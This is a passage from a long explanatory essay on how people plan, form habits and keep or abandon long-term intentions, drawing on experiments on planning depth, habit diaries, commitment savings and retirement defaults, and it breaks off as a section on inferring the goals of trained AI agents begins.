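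Huys and colleagues estimated that 40 of the 46 people were more likely to stop thinking ahead after a large loss than after other moves. Giving losses extra weight did not explain this pruning. In the 140-pence group, pruning cost people nothing, because they could always avoid the loss by choosing an equally good sequence. In the other groups it cost them money, but they seemed to prune just as much. The researchers concluded that people prune by reflex, not in response to what is at stake.

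That conclusion depends on the researchers' model. People in the groups with smaller losses did take the profitable path through the loss more often. The researchers attribute this to the size of the loss itself, but with only 15 or 16 people in each group, they could have missed a real difference in pruning. The experiment is better evidence that people prune than that they can't adjust how much they prune.

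Pruning can also make a person's choices look incoherent. When accepting a large loss would earn them more overall, people often accepted it at the start of a three-move round but tended to avoid the same moves at the end of a five-move round. They wanted as much money as possible both times and had looked less far along one path, but an observer might conclude that their goals had changed.

### Looking ahead in a board game

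Chess players and psychologists have long debated whether experts see further ahead or just recognize good positions. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (2023), van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues studied this question with a simpler game. Two players take turns placing pieces on a board of four rows and nine columns, and the first to get four in a row wins. The game has about 12 quadrillion possible unfinished positions, so nobody can search them all.

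The researchers' model of a player gives each position a rough score by counting certain patterns of pieces. It then searches through possible moves and replies, extending whichever line of play currently looks best for both sides and dropping moves with low scores. It also leaves out some patterns at random to mimic inattention. After the researchers fitted the model to each of 40 players, it correctly predicted 41 percent of the moves held back for testing, far more than chance. It predicted people well only when it included the scores, the search and the random omissions. In a separate experiment with ten people, players tended to look at the squares included in the model's search.

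Another 30 people played five sessions each. Their ratings rose by about 90 points on the Elo scale, which chess also uses. A player who improves this much can expect to score about 63 percent against their former self. The researchers attribute 36 of the points to looking further ahead and 46 to overlooking less. They found no improvement in how well players evaluated positions. Planning depth, the length of the main line of play in the model's search, rose by about a quarter of a move per session. It also rose with practice among 1,000 people who had played at least 100 games on a phone app, though these players got better at evaluating positions too.

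The estimated depth was usually four to six moves counting both players, or only two or three of a person's own. This is probably too high, since players report looking less far ahead and earlier studies found smaller numbers. The model also often keeps searching after its choice is settled, whereas people tend to stop, and correcting for this lowers the estimate. The evidence that depth increases with practice is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular depth.

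Deeper search also didn't guarantee better play. When 30 people had 5, 10 or 20 seconds for each move, they looked further ahead with more time but played no better. Based on the model, they seem to have also overlooked more patterns, cancelling the benefit.

In *Searching for answers*, Gobet and Waters (2023) discuss these results as part of the old debate about recognition and search. The two may work together. In a memory test, stronger players were better at reconstructing the patterns that the model uses to score positions. Van Opheusden and colleagues suggest that recognizing these patterns faster lets people evaluate more positions in the same time, and so look further ahead.

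People new to a game may not look far ahead at all. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (2025) describes them as relying on quick, shallow simulation.

*Experience-Sensitive Game Learning* (2026) describes grading each move in a similar game against a strong solver to find out whether practice shifts players from relying on nearby patterns to making strategic choices. The grades don't depend on a theory of how players think, but for the same reason they can't show whether a good move came from looking ahead.

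### Planning on a simplified map

People can also save effort by simplifying the problem before they search. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, asked which obstacles people take into account when they plan a route through a maze. They defined the value of a simplified mental map as

value of the map = utility of the route it leads to − number of obstacles on it

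Each step of the route subtracts 1 point, and so does each obstacle included. If ignoring an obstacle would add four steps, including it is worth 4 − 1, or 3 points. An obstacle that would never affect the route isn't worth including.

In the first experiment, 161 people moved a dot through 12 mazes, each with seven obstacles, then rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. They reported more awareness of the obstacles that the best simplified map would include. In another experiment, 78 people had to remember where obstacles had been. Some of these obstacles lay far from the best route but mattered for choosing it, and the theory also predicted people's memory for obstacles in this experiment.

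People might remember an obstacle just because they looked at it or passed it. The researchers therefore showed the same patterns to 88 people who had no route to plan, and had another 80 follow a trail of crumbs along someone else's route. The theory still explained part of the planners' memory after accounting for these two groups' memory. It also held up against ten other explanations, including distance from the route and several kinds of search. Ho and colleagues had registered their main predictions in advance, with the penalty for each obstacle set at 1, so they could not have chosen that value to fit the results.

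The theory doesn't explain how people find a good map. The researchers' program tried every combination of obstacles. With seven obstacles, that means planning a route on 128 maps, which is far more work than planning once on the full map. Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026), in *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*, propose a method that takes less work. A person starts imagining the route with almost nothing on the map, checks where it is heading, and adds an object only when it seems likely to matter. Their model makes useful predictions while keeping track of only a few objects.

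Dividing a task into parts saves even more work. Ten options at each of six steps make a million sequences. Someone who first settles on a halfway point, then plans three steps to it and three steps beyond it, has only 2,000 to consider. *Resource-rational Task Decomposition to Minimize Planning Costs* (Correa, Ho and colleagues, 2020) argues that people choose such subtasks to make planning easier. But someone who chooses a bad halfway point may never consider the best route.

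### Heuristics within a search

In these experiments, heuristics mostly guide search. In the board game, rough scores determine which moves a player considers and substitute for looking further ahead. Pruning stops the search along one branch while it continues along others. A simplified map reduces what the search has to cover. Using a heuristic therefore doesn't show that someone failed to plan.

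Some heuristics do replace search, as the doctor's rule for antibiotics does. Satisficing can involve search or replace it. A person may carefully imagine how each apartment would suit them and rent the first that is good enough, or just take the first one under a certain rent.

Like the two-stage task, these experiments gave people a clear goal and showed them the options. But the cook has to notice that there is something to plan, and she has to think of the dishes herself. She may choose Monday's dinner by what is about to spoil, look ahead to Tuesday to use up the leftovers, and have pasta on Wednesday because she always does.

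## Diaries of everyday behavior: habit and intention

To study how people act when nobody has set them a task, psychologists can use experience sampling, also called ecological momentary assessment. A watch or phone prompts people several times during an ordinary day to report what they are doing and answer a few questions about it. This way, they don't have to reconstruct the week afterwards, when they would have forgotten most of the uneventful parts.

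### The same thing in the same place

The common claim that nearly half of daily behavior is habitual goes back to Wood, Quinn and Kashy's *Habits in Everyday Life* (2002). The researchers gave students at Texas A&M University a wristwatch that chimed every hour. In the first study, 70 students kept a diary for a day, writing down one thing they were doing at each chime. In the second, 209 students kept it for two days, could list several things at once, and also wrote down what they were thinking about.

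The researchers counted a behavior as a habit if the student did it "just about every day" and usually in the same place. By this definition, 35 percent of the behaviors in the first study were habits, and 43 percent in the second. Washing, dressing, going to bed and getting up qualified most often. *A new look at habits and the interface between habits and goals* (Wood and Neal, 2007) puts the share at about 45 percent for both students and other adults.

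This definition covers repetition and place but not what the person is thinking. Under it, a student who sits at the same library desk every day has a habit even if they think hard about what to read there, but someone doesn't have a habit if they bite their nails wherever they happen to be.

The students' thoughts give some idea of how automatic these habits were. In the first study, students were thinking about something else during 60 percent of their habits and 29 percent of their other behaviors. In the second, the figures were 51 and 36 percent. Students also reported thinking less before starting a habit, by about 0.6 points on a five-point scale. Habits therefore needed less attention than other behaviors, but only by degree. Multiplying the averages suggests that in both studies only about a fifth of all behaviors were habits that students performed while thinking about something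 else. Roughly another fifth were less regular behaviors that they performed the same way.

### Six messages a day for a week

Rebar, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *How habitual is everyday life?*, asked people directly whether their actions were automatic. For a week, 105 adults, 76 in Australia and 29 in the UK, received six text messages a day. McLaurin, Gardner and colleagues (2024) describe the method in *Do people rely more on habits when sleepy?*, which analyzes what is evidently the same set of 3,755 reports. Each message came at a random moment within a two-hour window, and people had 30 minutes to answer. They described what they had been doing and rated, from 1 to 7, how far they had decided to do it "automatically" and "without thinking". They also rated how automatically they had carried it out and how well it matched a plan or goal.

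People had started 65 percent of the actions by habit and carried out 88 percent by habit, and they had intended 76 percent. These shares did not vary with age, sex or other background. *Most of your actions are driven by habit, not thought* (Rebar, 2025) adds that only two of the 105 people said they always acted intentionally and never from habit. According to McLaurin and colleagues, more than two-thirds of the variation in how habitually people started actions was within the same person, from moment to moment over the week. People acted slightly more from habit when they were sleepier than usual, but sleepiness explained only 2 percent of that variation.

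The University of Surrey's press release *Our actions are dictated by “autopilot”, not choice, finds new study* (2025) reports that 46 percent of behaviors were both started by habit and intended. This figure can be combined with the others only if they are all shares of the same total, which they seem to be, since the journal abstract gives the 65, 88 and 76 percent as shares of all observed behaviors. Only CQUniversity's *Habit drives most daily actions, research reveals* (2025) differs, giving the 88 percent as a share "of habits", probably by mistake. Subtraction then gives the rest of the table, in percent of all reported actions.

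| | Intended | Not intended | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started by habit | 46 | 19 | 65 |
| Not started by habit | 30 | 5 | 35 |
| Total | 76 | 24 | 100 |

Some accounts of the study, including one on the website Silicon Canals, put the habitual but unintended share at 17 percent instead of 19. Young (2025) reports in *How much of our life is lived on autopilot?* that a sixth of the actions were unintended and both started and carried out by habit, which may explain the lower figure. The other 2 percent would then be actions that people started by habit but carried out with some thought.

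The Surrey release presents the 46 percent overlap as a sign that people form habits that support their goals and often disrupt habits that don't. But people started 65 percent of their actions by habit and intended 76 percent, so even if habit and intention were unrelated, about 49 percent of actions would be both habitual and intended (0.65 × 0.76), slightly more than the researchers found. People intended 71 percent of the actions they started by habit (46 out of 65) and 86 percent of the actions they thought about first (30 out of 35).

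The researchers also had to turn ratings into a yes or a no. The average rating for starting an action automatically was 4.34, just above the middle of the scale, so the 65 percent depends a good deal on the cutoff they chose.

### Starting an action and carrying it out

In *Habitual Instigation and Habitual Execution*, Gardner, Phillips and Judah distinguish between selecting and starting an action by habit and carrying out its smaller steps by habit. A man who drives to a hospital for the first time has chosen to make the trip, but he changes gear and checks his mirrors by habit. Someone who runs every day after work may set off without deciding to and then have to concentrate on the pace. In the study by Rebar and colleagues, people started exercise by habit more often than other activities, but carried it out by habit less often.

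The 65 percent figure is more useful than the 88 percent figure for judging how much people search for ways to reach an outcome. As Silicon Canals points out, the researchers counted an action as carried out by habit if habit helped with any part of it. Almost any action a practiced adult performs would qualify, including the most carefully planned. For example, a jogger watching for the next turn on an unfamiliar route still doesn't think about each stride.

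The two kinds of habit are also hard to distinguish, because a step in an action is itself an action. If the driver had received a message as she turned towards the closed bridge, she would probably have said, truthfully, that she was driving to work and intended to. The diary would then have recorded a habit in line with an intention while she was making a mistake.

Random prompts are also more likely to arrive during long activities than short ones. Someone who decides to write a report and spends four hours on it has made one decision. The same person may lock a door or switch on a light twenty times that day without a prompt arriving during any of those acts. The 65 percent is therefore closer to a share of waking time than to a share of decisions, although Rebar writes that about two-thirds of daily decisions are automated. The researchers suspect that they missed many of the smallest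 habits, so a count of separate acts would probably give a higher figure.

### Why habits usually suit people's purposes

People seldom repeat something for months unless they get something out of it. Someone who switches from cereal to overnight oats has to remember to prepare them each evening at first, and after a while does it without deciding to. Rebar cites a 2021 study in which habits took between four and 335 days to form. The intention comes first and the habit preserves it. Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig give a similar account, in which people choose an action for its results and repetition makes it habitual. *Habit in Personality and Social Psychology* (Wood, 2017) likewise describes habits as a means of reaching long-term goals.

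The psychologists Arie Kruglanski and Ewa Szumowska went further in 2020, arguing that habitual behavior is itself goal-driven. In their view, a habit is a well-practiced way of reaching a goal, which still governs the behavior even though the person no longer has to think about it. The habit should therefore weaken once the goal stops mattering or the action stops serving it. People may take a while to notice that this has happened, which would explain why they sometimes continue the habit anyway.

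The failed laboratory attempts to create habits that outlast their purpose support this view. The diaries are weaker evidence for it than they seem, because an action can match an intention without depending on it. To test for dependence, a researcher would have to change the intention and see whether the action stopped, and no diary study did that.

A well-known 2011 experiment by David Neal, Wendy Wood and colleagues came close. They gave cinema visitors either fresh or week-old popcorn. People who usually ate popcorn at the cinema ate about as much stale popcorn as fresh, although they disliked it. In a meeting room, people with the same habit ate less stale popcorn than fresh. If a wish for tasty food had governed their eating, the setting should not have mattered. Kruglanski and Szumowska could answer that the cinema activated another goal, such as enjoying a night out in the usual way.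 But if a researcher can always add another goal after the fact, no behavior could count against the theory.

The time-pressure experiments are harder to explain this way, since people who had to respond in half a second often gave an old response that they knew was now wrong and that served no goal they had in the task. Kruglanski and Szumowska are probably right about most of the habits in the diaries, which people would drop if the habits became pointless, but not about every action that a familiar situation sets off.

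Part of the dispute is about how to define a habit. De Houwer (2019), in *On How Definitions of Habits Can Complicate Habit Research*, notes that many researchers define a habit as behavior that a stimulus triggers without any representation of a goal. Under that definition, a goal-driven habit is a contradiction, and researchers must rule out a goal before they can call a behavior a habit, which neither diary study tried to do. Wood and colleagues, in their 2021 review, attribute the dispute to the assumption that behavior must be either completely goal-directed or completely indifferent to goals. They would rather test when each kind of control takes over.

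### Snacks people meant to avoid

According to habit theory, strong habits override conflicting intentions, so the stronger people's habits are, the less their intentions should affect what they do. Many studies had seemed to confirm this, but most had compared a habit with an intention to do the same thing, such as driving to work. The two usually go together, so these studies included few people whose habits and intentions conflicted.

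Gardner, Corbridge and McGowan (2015), in *Do habits always override intentions?*, looked for a real clash. They asked 239 adults in the UK how automatically they ate unhealthy snacks and how strongly they intended to *avoid* them over the next two weeks. Two weeks later, people reported how often they had eaten each of 21 snack foods, 14 of which the researchers classed as unhealthy. The analysis amounts to fitting the equation

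snacks eaten = *a* + *b* × intention to avoid + *c* × habit + *d* × (intention to avoid × habit)

A successful intention makes *b* negative, and a habit of snacking makes *c* positive. If habit overrides intention, *d* should be positive, because it then cancels part of *b* in people with strong habits. The standardized estimates were −0.17 for *b*, 0.23 for *c* and −0.08 for *d*. The estimate of *d* was too small to distinguish from zero, and its sign was the opposite of the one the theory predicts.

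People with strong snacking habits could therefore act on an intention to avoid snacks about as well as anyone else. But habit and intention both had only weak influences on snacking. Together with age, sex, body mass index and education, they explained only 11 percent of the differences in how much people snacked, which leaves a wide gap between intention and action.

The totals also don't show what happened on each occasion. Someone who resisted the biscuits ten times and gave in four times gets a single score for the fortnight, which doesn't show whether habit completely overrode intention on those four occasions. Gardner and colleagues make this point and suggest measuring habit and intention at the moment of eating.

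### What people can report about themselves

Students can probably say fairly accurately how often and where they eat breakfast, but it is much harder for them to say what made them start. The diary by Wood, Quinn and Kashy mostly avoids this difficulty by measuring repetition, but measures of repetition and automaticity can disagree. In *Reflecting on non-reflective action*, students who commuted to university by public transport gave answers that implied a fairly strong habit when it was measured by repetition at the same place or time, but they scored below the middle of the scale for doing it automatically.

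People tend to overlook habit as a cause of their behavior. *Illusory Feelings, Elusive Habits* (Mazar and Wood, 2022) examined coffee drinking among 112 American students. According to USC Dornsife's *Wake up and smell the habit*, participants said that tiredness influenced their coffee drinking about twice as much as habit did. The researchers then recorded participants' coffee drinking and tiredness every two hours for a week, and found that habit strength predicted coffee drinking at least as well as tiredness did. In an online experiment with 809 adults, participants likewise attributed helping someone to their inner states and underrated habit. They made the same mistake when paid for accuracy and when explaining other people's behavior.

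The coffee drinkers were partly right, since tiredness may be why they took up coffee. *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* suggests why they overlooked habit. Planning usually takes conscious attention, so people notice themselves doing it, whereas a habit can select an action without their noticing. If participants in the study by Rebar and colleagues also mistook some habits for decisions, the true share of actions started by habit would be above 65 percent and the intended share below 76 percent.

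People can also give reasons for a choice they never made. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked which face they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons, but in three of 15 rounds used sleight of hand to swap in the other one. People noticed no more than about a quarter of the switches. When they missed a switch, they explained why they had chosen the face in front of them, sometimes citing a feature that only this face had. The researchers called this choice blindness.

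Someone whose phone buzzes while they are looking in the fridge may invent a purpose in the same way, which would make the 76 percent too high. If they also misremember having decided to look, the 65 percent could be too low. But nobody gave the diary participants false evidence about what they had done, and most probably cared more about their own plans than about a stranger's face. The experiment shows that people can make up reasons without noticing, but it doesn't show how often they do so in daily life. The wording of the question about intentions may matter more. People may have said yes because they generally mean to eat lunch or answer email, even if the intention played no part that day.

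Other errors make habit look *more* common than it is. People also act without thinking when they are startled or tempted by something new, and the questions about automatic action don't distinguish these cases from learned habits. A person two hours into a task may have forgotten deciding to begin it. Volunteers for a week of text messages are probably more conscientious than average, and conscientious people form habits more readily. The messages themselves may make habit look less common. *Dynamic representations of theory testing in physical activity using ecological momentary assessment* warns that asking people about an automatic process may interrupt it, and someone who expects six questions a day may start to think more about what they are doing.

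Nobody has measured these errors in the diaries, but a rough calculation shows how much they could matter. If a fifth of the actions that people called automatic were not habits, the share of habits would fall from 65 percent to 52. If instead a fifth of the supposed decisions were habits, it would rise to 72. With both errors, it would be 59. The 76 percent for intention is more likely to be too high than too low, since overlooked habits, invented reasons and vague standing intentions all raise it.

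## Keeping to plans over months and years

A student who starts medical school at 18 may be 30 before she works without supervision. By then she has turned down better-paid jobs, moved cities for training posts and studied many evenings when she wanted to go out. Parents arrange two decades around their children, and workers in their thirties put aside money for their seventies. Long projects like these are the strongest evidence that people pursue goals coherently, because thousands of choices have to fit together.

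Suppose the student has a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving up on any given day. Her chance of lasting ten years would then be 0.999<sup>3,650</sup>, or less than 3 percent. For four students in five to last that long, the daily chance of giving up would have to be about 1 in 16,000. The high share of habit in the diaries doesn't weaken this case, because a student who walks to the hospital without thinking is still following her plan. But if she reconsidered her career every morning, she would probably end up quitting on a bad one.

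### Deciding once

In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), the philosopher Michael Bratman explained why people don't need to keep making the same decision. In his account, an intention is a commitment and not just a strong desire. A person can want to spend Saturday both at the beach and at home, but can't sensibly intend both. Once she decides on the beach, that intention guides her thinking until Saturday, and then she goes unless she has reconsidered.

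A student who intends to become a surgeon has to work out how to do it, for example by finding a loan and a place to train. She also rules out options that don't fit the plan, such as a two-year job abroad, without comparing their merits with those of surgery. Her plan can be sketchy at first, and she fills in each part when she needs it.

Bratman argued that people need such commitments because they have little time to deliberate and must coordinate with others and with their own later selves. A hospital can't schedule operations if its surgeons may change careers overnight. A rough calculation shows how keeping to a plan can save effort. Suppose a thorough career review would take the student 1 unit of time and worry, and has a 2 percent chance of revealing a change worth 20 units. The average gain is only 0.4 units, so she should not do the review. If her hands begin to shake, the chance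 might rise to 50 percent and the average gain to 10, which would make the review worthwhile.

One objection is that sticking to a plan seems irrational when something better is available. Bratman answered that people should judge their habits of reconsidering plans by how well those habits work over time. A good habit will sometimes lead someone to keep a plan she would have done better to drop. He also denied that adopting a foolish plan creates a reason to carry it out.

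A person who keeps to her plans doesn't maximize a utility function on every occasion, because she never considers some options she would have preferred. Her choices still fit together, and she does most of her searching for options when she adopts a plan and when she fills in its details. But Bratman was describing how sensible planners reason, and people may intend to do many things they never do.

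### From intending to acting

In surveys that ask people what they intend to do and later what they did, the average correlation between the two is 0.53. Intentions account for 28 percent of the variance in behavior (0.53²). But a regular runner who intends to run would probably run even without that intention, so the correlation doesn't show that the intention caused the behavior.

Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?*, combined 47 experiments in which a treatment strengthened the intentions of randomly chosen participants. On average, intentions rose by 0.66 standard deviations and behavior by 0.36. The typical treated person thus had a stronger intention than about 75 percent of the comparison group, but did more of the intended behavior than about 64 percent.

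The surveys and experiments agree quite well, although Prestwich et al. (2015) conclude that people have less intentional control over their behavior than the surveys had suggested. The surveys found a correlation of 0.53 between intentions and behavior, so people whose intentions differ by 0.66 standard deviations should differ in behavior by 0.53 × 0.66, or 0.35, standard deviations. This is almost exactly what the experiments found. The survey result seems stronger only because a correlation of 0.53 sounds high.

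The true effect of intentions may be smaller, because a course that persuades people to exercise may also teach them how. McDermott (2016) notes that a later meta-analysis by Rhodes and Dickau contrasts with Webb and Sheeran's result. Another review, cited in *If-then planning* (Bieleke, Keller and Gollwitzer, 2021), found that only about half of people who intend to be physically active follow through.

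These studies don't test Bratman's account very directly. Someone who ticks "strongly agree" beside "I intend to exercise more" may be expressing a hope, without having given up anything or decided when to start.

### If-then plans

In 1993 the psychologist Peter Gollwitzer distinguished goal intentions, such as "I want to eat more fruit", from implementation intentions, which specify when, where and how to act. Implementation intentions work best in an if-then form, such as "If I am looking for a snack, then I will eat an apple first". According to Bieleke and colleagues, such a plan makes people notice the situation more readily and links it to the response, so that they respond with little thought. A person can thus create something like a habit with a single decision instead of months of repetition.

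Across 642 tests, such plans improved thoughts, feelings and behavior by between 0.27 and 0.66 standard deviations, depending on the outcome. They helped most when people were highly motivated and had rehearsed the plan. The most recent meta-analysis, by Breitwieser et al., covers 42 studies published up to 2025, with 12,957 children in total. The average effect was 0.31 standard deviations, and it was larger in studies of younger children. Breitwieser et al. suggest that these plans help most when people have little ability to regulate themselves.

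A habit in the strict sense would continue even if its result became unwelcome. Bieleke and colleagues describe three experiments by Legrand and others, with 240 students in total, that nearly test this. The students had to pick a card of the right color as fast as possible. One correct card always appeared early, so choosing it was the quickest response, but it had an unpleasant consequence. Some students had only the goal of being fast, while others had an if-then plan for responding to a matching card. The table shows how often, in percent, they chose the early card in the first and last quarters of each experiment.

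| Consequence of choosing the early card | Goal only, first → last quarter | If-then plan, first → last quarter |
|---|---|---|
| A burst of noise | 74 → 60 | 72 → 70 |
| Extra key presses | 73 → 63 | 74 → 77 |
| Losing money | 60 → 39 | 72 → 31 |

Students with a plan put up with small annoyances but changed it when the early card cost them money. This roughly matches Bratman's view that people should keep their intentions despite minor drawbacks but reconsider them when something important changes. The experiments were short, though, and the students saw the consequences at once. Someone following a plan for years may get no such signal that it has become a mistake.

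### Drinking less than usual

Some people may keep their intentions better because they plan better. *Goal-directed behavior and hippocampal activity predict real-life impact of drinking intentions* (Ebrahimi, Musial and colleagues, 2025) examined this in 67 people in Germany with alcohol use disorder who were not seeking treatment. They played a two-stage game with spaceships and planets, from which the researchers estimated *w*, the weight each person gave to planning. Then, for up to a year, the researchers used a phone app to ask them every two days what they had drunk and every eight days whether they planned to limit their drinking over the next eight days.

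People with a higher *w* resolved to drink less no more often than others, and they drank about as much on days without such a resolution. But they were better at drinking less when they had resolved to. On days covered by a resolution, the researchers' model implies about 2.5 grams of alcohol for the person with the highest *w* and 8.4 grams for the person with the lowest. Both figures are far below the overall average of 32 grams a day, partly because the model uses logarithms, which reduce the influence of heavy drinking days. The difference came mainly from more days without any alcohol, not from smaller amounts on drinking days.

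The link remained after the researchers controlled for reasoning ability and working memory. Its size is uncertain, since the gap of 5.9 grams has a standard error of 3.4. The study was observational, and the participants played the game only once. As the dispute over two-stage tasks showed, a low *w* may mean someone misunderstood the rules. Ebrahimi and colleagues used a detailed story to prevent this, but people who follow instructions carefully may also be more careful about their resolutions. Even so, few other studies have linked a laboratory measure of planning to what people do over many months.

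### A hundred now or more next month

People also abandon plans because they want something different when the time comes. One common cause is present bias, which means giving extra weight to whatever is available immediately. In the simplest model, a person values a series of payments *x* as

value = *x*<sub>now</sub> + *β* × (sum of all later payments)

where *β* is less than 1. Suppose *β* is 0.7 and the person can have 100 now or 120 in a month. The 120 is worth only 0.7 × 120, or 84, so she takes the 100. If both payments are a year further off, the 100 is worth 70 and the 120 is still worth 84, so she prefers to wait. When the year has passed, she faces the original choice and takes the 100 after all.

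Ordinary impatience doesn't cause this reversal. If every month of delay multiplied a payment's value by 0.8, she would take 100 now over 120 in a month, which would be worth 96 to her now. Adding a year to both delays would multiply both values by 0.8<sup>12</sup>, so she would still prefer the 100.

A person who foresees her own reversal has a reason to restrict her choices. If she is left free to choose in a year's time, she knows she will take the 100, worth 70 to her today, instead of waiting a month for the 120. She would therefore prefer a guaranteed 110 at the later date, worth 77 to her today. Someone with one stable ranking would have no reason to accept less in order to lose an option. Schelling requested a hotel room without a television to restrict his own choices in this way.

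Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006), in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, tested whether people would accept such a restriction on their savings. They asked 1,777 current or former clients of a rural bank in the Philippines whether they would prefer 200 pesos now or a larger sum in a month, and then whether they would prefer 200 pesos in six months or a larger sum in seven. About 27.5 percent were more patient in the second choice, as present bias predicts, but 19.8 percent were less patient. The researchers regard this opposite pattern as mostly noise. If they are right, many of the apparent cases of present bias could be noise too.

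The bank then offered 710 of these clients an account that locked their money until they reached a date or an amount they had chosen. It paid the same 4 percent interest as an ordinary account, so the restriction was its only special feature. Still, 202 people opened one. Women who had shown present bias were 15.8 percentage points more likely to open one than other women, which suggests that their answers weren't just noise. For men, the difference was small and could have been due to chance.

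After a year, clients assigned to receive the offer had increased their savings by 411 pesos (about $8) more than the control group, a difference equal to 81 percent of their starting savings. This difference was significant only at the 10 percent level. A third group got the same visit and encouragement to save but no new account. Average savings did not grow reliably more among clients offered the account than in this third group, but those clients were about 6 percentage points more likely to have increased their savings at all.

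The account stopped people from withdrawing money but didn't make them deposit any, and half the accounts never held more than the opening deposit of 100 pesos. Of the 110 accounts that reached their date within the year, 109 stayed open with the money inside. Their owners may have wanted to keep saving or may just have done nothing. *When Commitment Fails*, a study of another Philippine account, which had regular installments and a penalty that clients chose, also reports a large average increase in savings.

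### Savings that start by default

Many American employers now enroll new workers in a 401(k) retirement account unless they opt out. Some also raise the worker's contribution every year by default. Opting in or out takes little effort and retirement can last decades, so a worker with a firm plan for old age should end up saving about the same whatever the default is. If the default makes a large and lasting difference, many workers probably have no such plan or don't act on it.

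Early studies found that automatic enrollment sharply raises participation in savings plans, and extrapolating from workers' first year suggests that default policies add 2.6 percent of income to savings. In *Smaller than We Thought?*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) calculated how much of this increase lasts in the long run. (James Choi is not the Choi who studied Dutch households.) They compared 62,430 people hired in the year after nine firms introduced such policies with 55,937 people hired in the year before.

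The researchers converted each worker's savings into the constant contribution rate that would have produced the same amount by the time they left the job. For example, someone who contributes 3 percent of her pay, gets no employer contribution and cashes out 42 percent of the balance on leaving has in effect saved about 1.7 percent. On this measure, the policies raised saving by only 0.6 percent of income on average. Automatic enrollment alone added 0.6 percent, yearly increases on top of existing automatic enrollment added 0.2, and the two together added 0.8.

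Part of automatic enrollment's early advantage disappeared because workers who had to enroll themselves caught up. NBER's *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools* reports that about 25 percent of these workers were participating after one month and 80 percent by the twentieth month. Workers also often rejected the yearly increases. In 21 plans, only 43 percent accepted the first increase and 29 percent the third. Acceptance is around 60 percent in plans run by the investment company Vanguard, but assuming that higher rate raises the estimate for the combined policies only from 0.8 to 1.1 percent of income.

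Many workers also left before they were entitled to keep their employer's contributions. On average, people withdrew 42 percent of their balances in cash when they changed or lost jobs. Employers may close accounts holding less than $1,000 unless the worker gives other instructions, so not all of these withdrawals were decisions to spend.

The catching up is evidence that many people intend to save and eventually do. The withdrawals suggest that the intention is often weak, or that people needed the money when they left. The estimate comes from only nine firms and assumes that workers repeat the same behavior in every later job. It also measures only the effect of the default, since everyone in the study had an account with payroll deductions and employer contributions to help them save for old age.

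### Patients who could not run errands

Intelligent people may still be unable to carry out a plan. Shallice and Burgess (1991), in *Deficits in strategy application following frontal lobe damage in man*, studied three people with injuries to the front of the brain. All three scored over 112, which is above average, on both the verbal and the practical parts of a standard intelligence test. Yet they failed at two tasks, running a set of errands in a real shopping area and working on six simple exercises in whatever order they liked. They typically spent too long on one part and neglected the rest.

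Shallice and Burgess ruled out poor memory and lack of motivation. They argued that the patients could form an intention but couldn't recall it later when nothing around them served as a reminder. Bratman's planner relies on the ability to recall intentions without reminders, since most of the time nothing in front of a student reminds her that she means to be a surgeon.

*Complex functions of human lateral frontopolar cortex* (Chau, Law and colleagues, 2025) describes a patient, Z.P., who had a similar difficulty. Researchers asked him to respond to an occasional signal while he did something else. He missed it more often than healthy people did, although he could repeat the instructions accurately. In another study, 18 patients with damage in the same region did well on a standard planning puzzle that supplied the rules and steps. They did badly without that structure, when they had to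 plan a trip for an imaginary couple within limits of time and money.

Much of this evidence comes from a few people with large brain injuries. For *The Paradox of the Frontal Lobe Paradox*, Newstead, Lewis and colleagues (2022) searched for research on patients who can describe a sensible course of action but can't follow it. They found only 28 relevant documents, including seven case studies, six of them from before 2000. Larger comparisons give some support. *The relationship between executive functions and fluid intelligence in multiple sclerosis* summarizes research on several groups of patients, including those with Parkinson's disease or schizophrenia. In general, lower intelligence largely explained their poor results on traditional tests of planning and control, but not their difficulty in juggling several tasks.

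Follow-through is therefore at least partly separate from the intelligence that standard tests measure. It is less clear how much healthy people differ in it, and performance on a half-hour errand is limited evidence of how well someone would keep to a ten-year plan.

### The student and the medical school

A medical student has exams to pass, loans to repay, teachers who notice when she is absent and classmates following the same plan. If she tried to learn anatomy alone from a book, she might give up within months. Her low daily chance of giving up may therefore be due to the school as much as to the student herself. Since her surroundings keep reminding her of the plan, she may rarely need the ability that the three patients had lost.

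Researchers can separate the two influences by changing the surroundings of some people and not others. The savings policies roughly allowed this comparison, since the same firms hired similar people just before and after each change. The effect was large at first but mostly faded, so the defaults made little difference in the long run. These findings probably don't carry over to deadlines, debts or family expectations, because people can easily override a default, but a student can't opt out of the result of a failed exam.

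Another way is to follow people after a structure disappears, as happens with retirement saving when they leave a job. Many then spend part of what they had put aside. Among people with similar balances, those hired under policies that made saving the default cashed out about as much as the rest. They cashed out a larger share overall mainly because more of them left with small accounts.

People choose many of the structures that hold them to their plans, which is harder to account for. The Philippine savers asked the bank to lock up their money, and 167 of them also bought a box for their coins that only the bank could open. A student may enroll partly because she knows she wouldn't study without exams. The school then keeps her working, but she planned for that when she enrolled.

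An experiment could separate these cases by asking people whether they want a deadline or a locked account, then randomly assigning one to some of those who want it and some of those who don't. If it helped only those who wanted it, the structure would mainly help people carry out their own plans. If it helped both groups equally, much of the order in people's lives might come from rules they never chose. In the Philippines, the bank let clients refuse the account, so the results don't show how it would have affected the 508 who did.

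## What has been inferred from humans about artificial agents

An artificial agent is a computer program that takes actions to complete a task, such as searching files and running code. Companies build the most capable ones by training large neural networks, which means adjusting billions of numbers until the network's output scores well. Nobody programs the agent's goals directly. Some writers try to predict what this training might produce by comparing it to natural selection, with humans as their main example.

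### From handaxes to the moon

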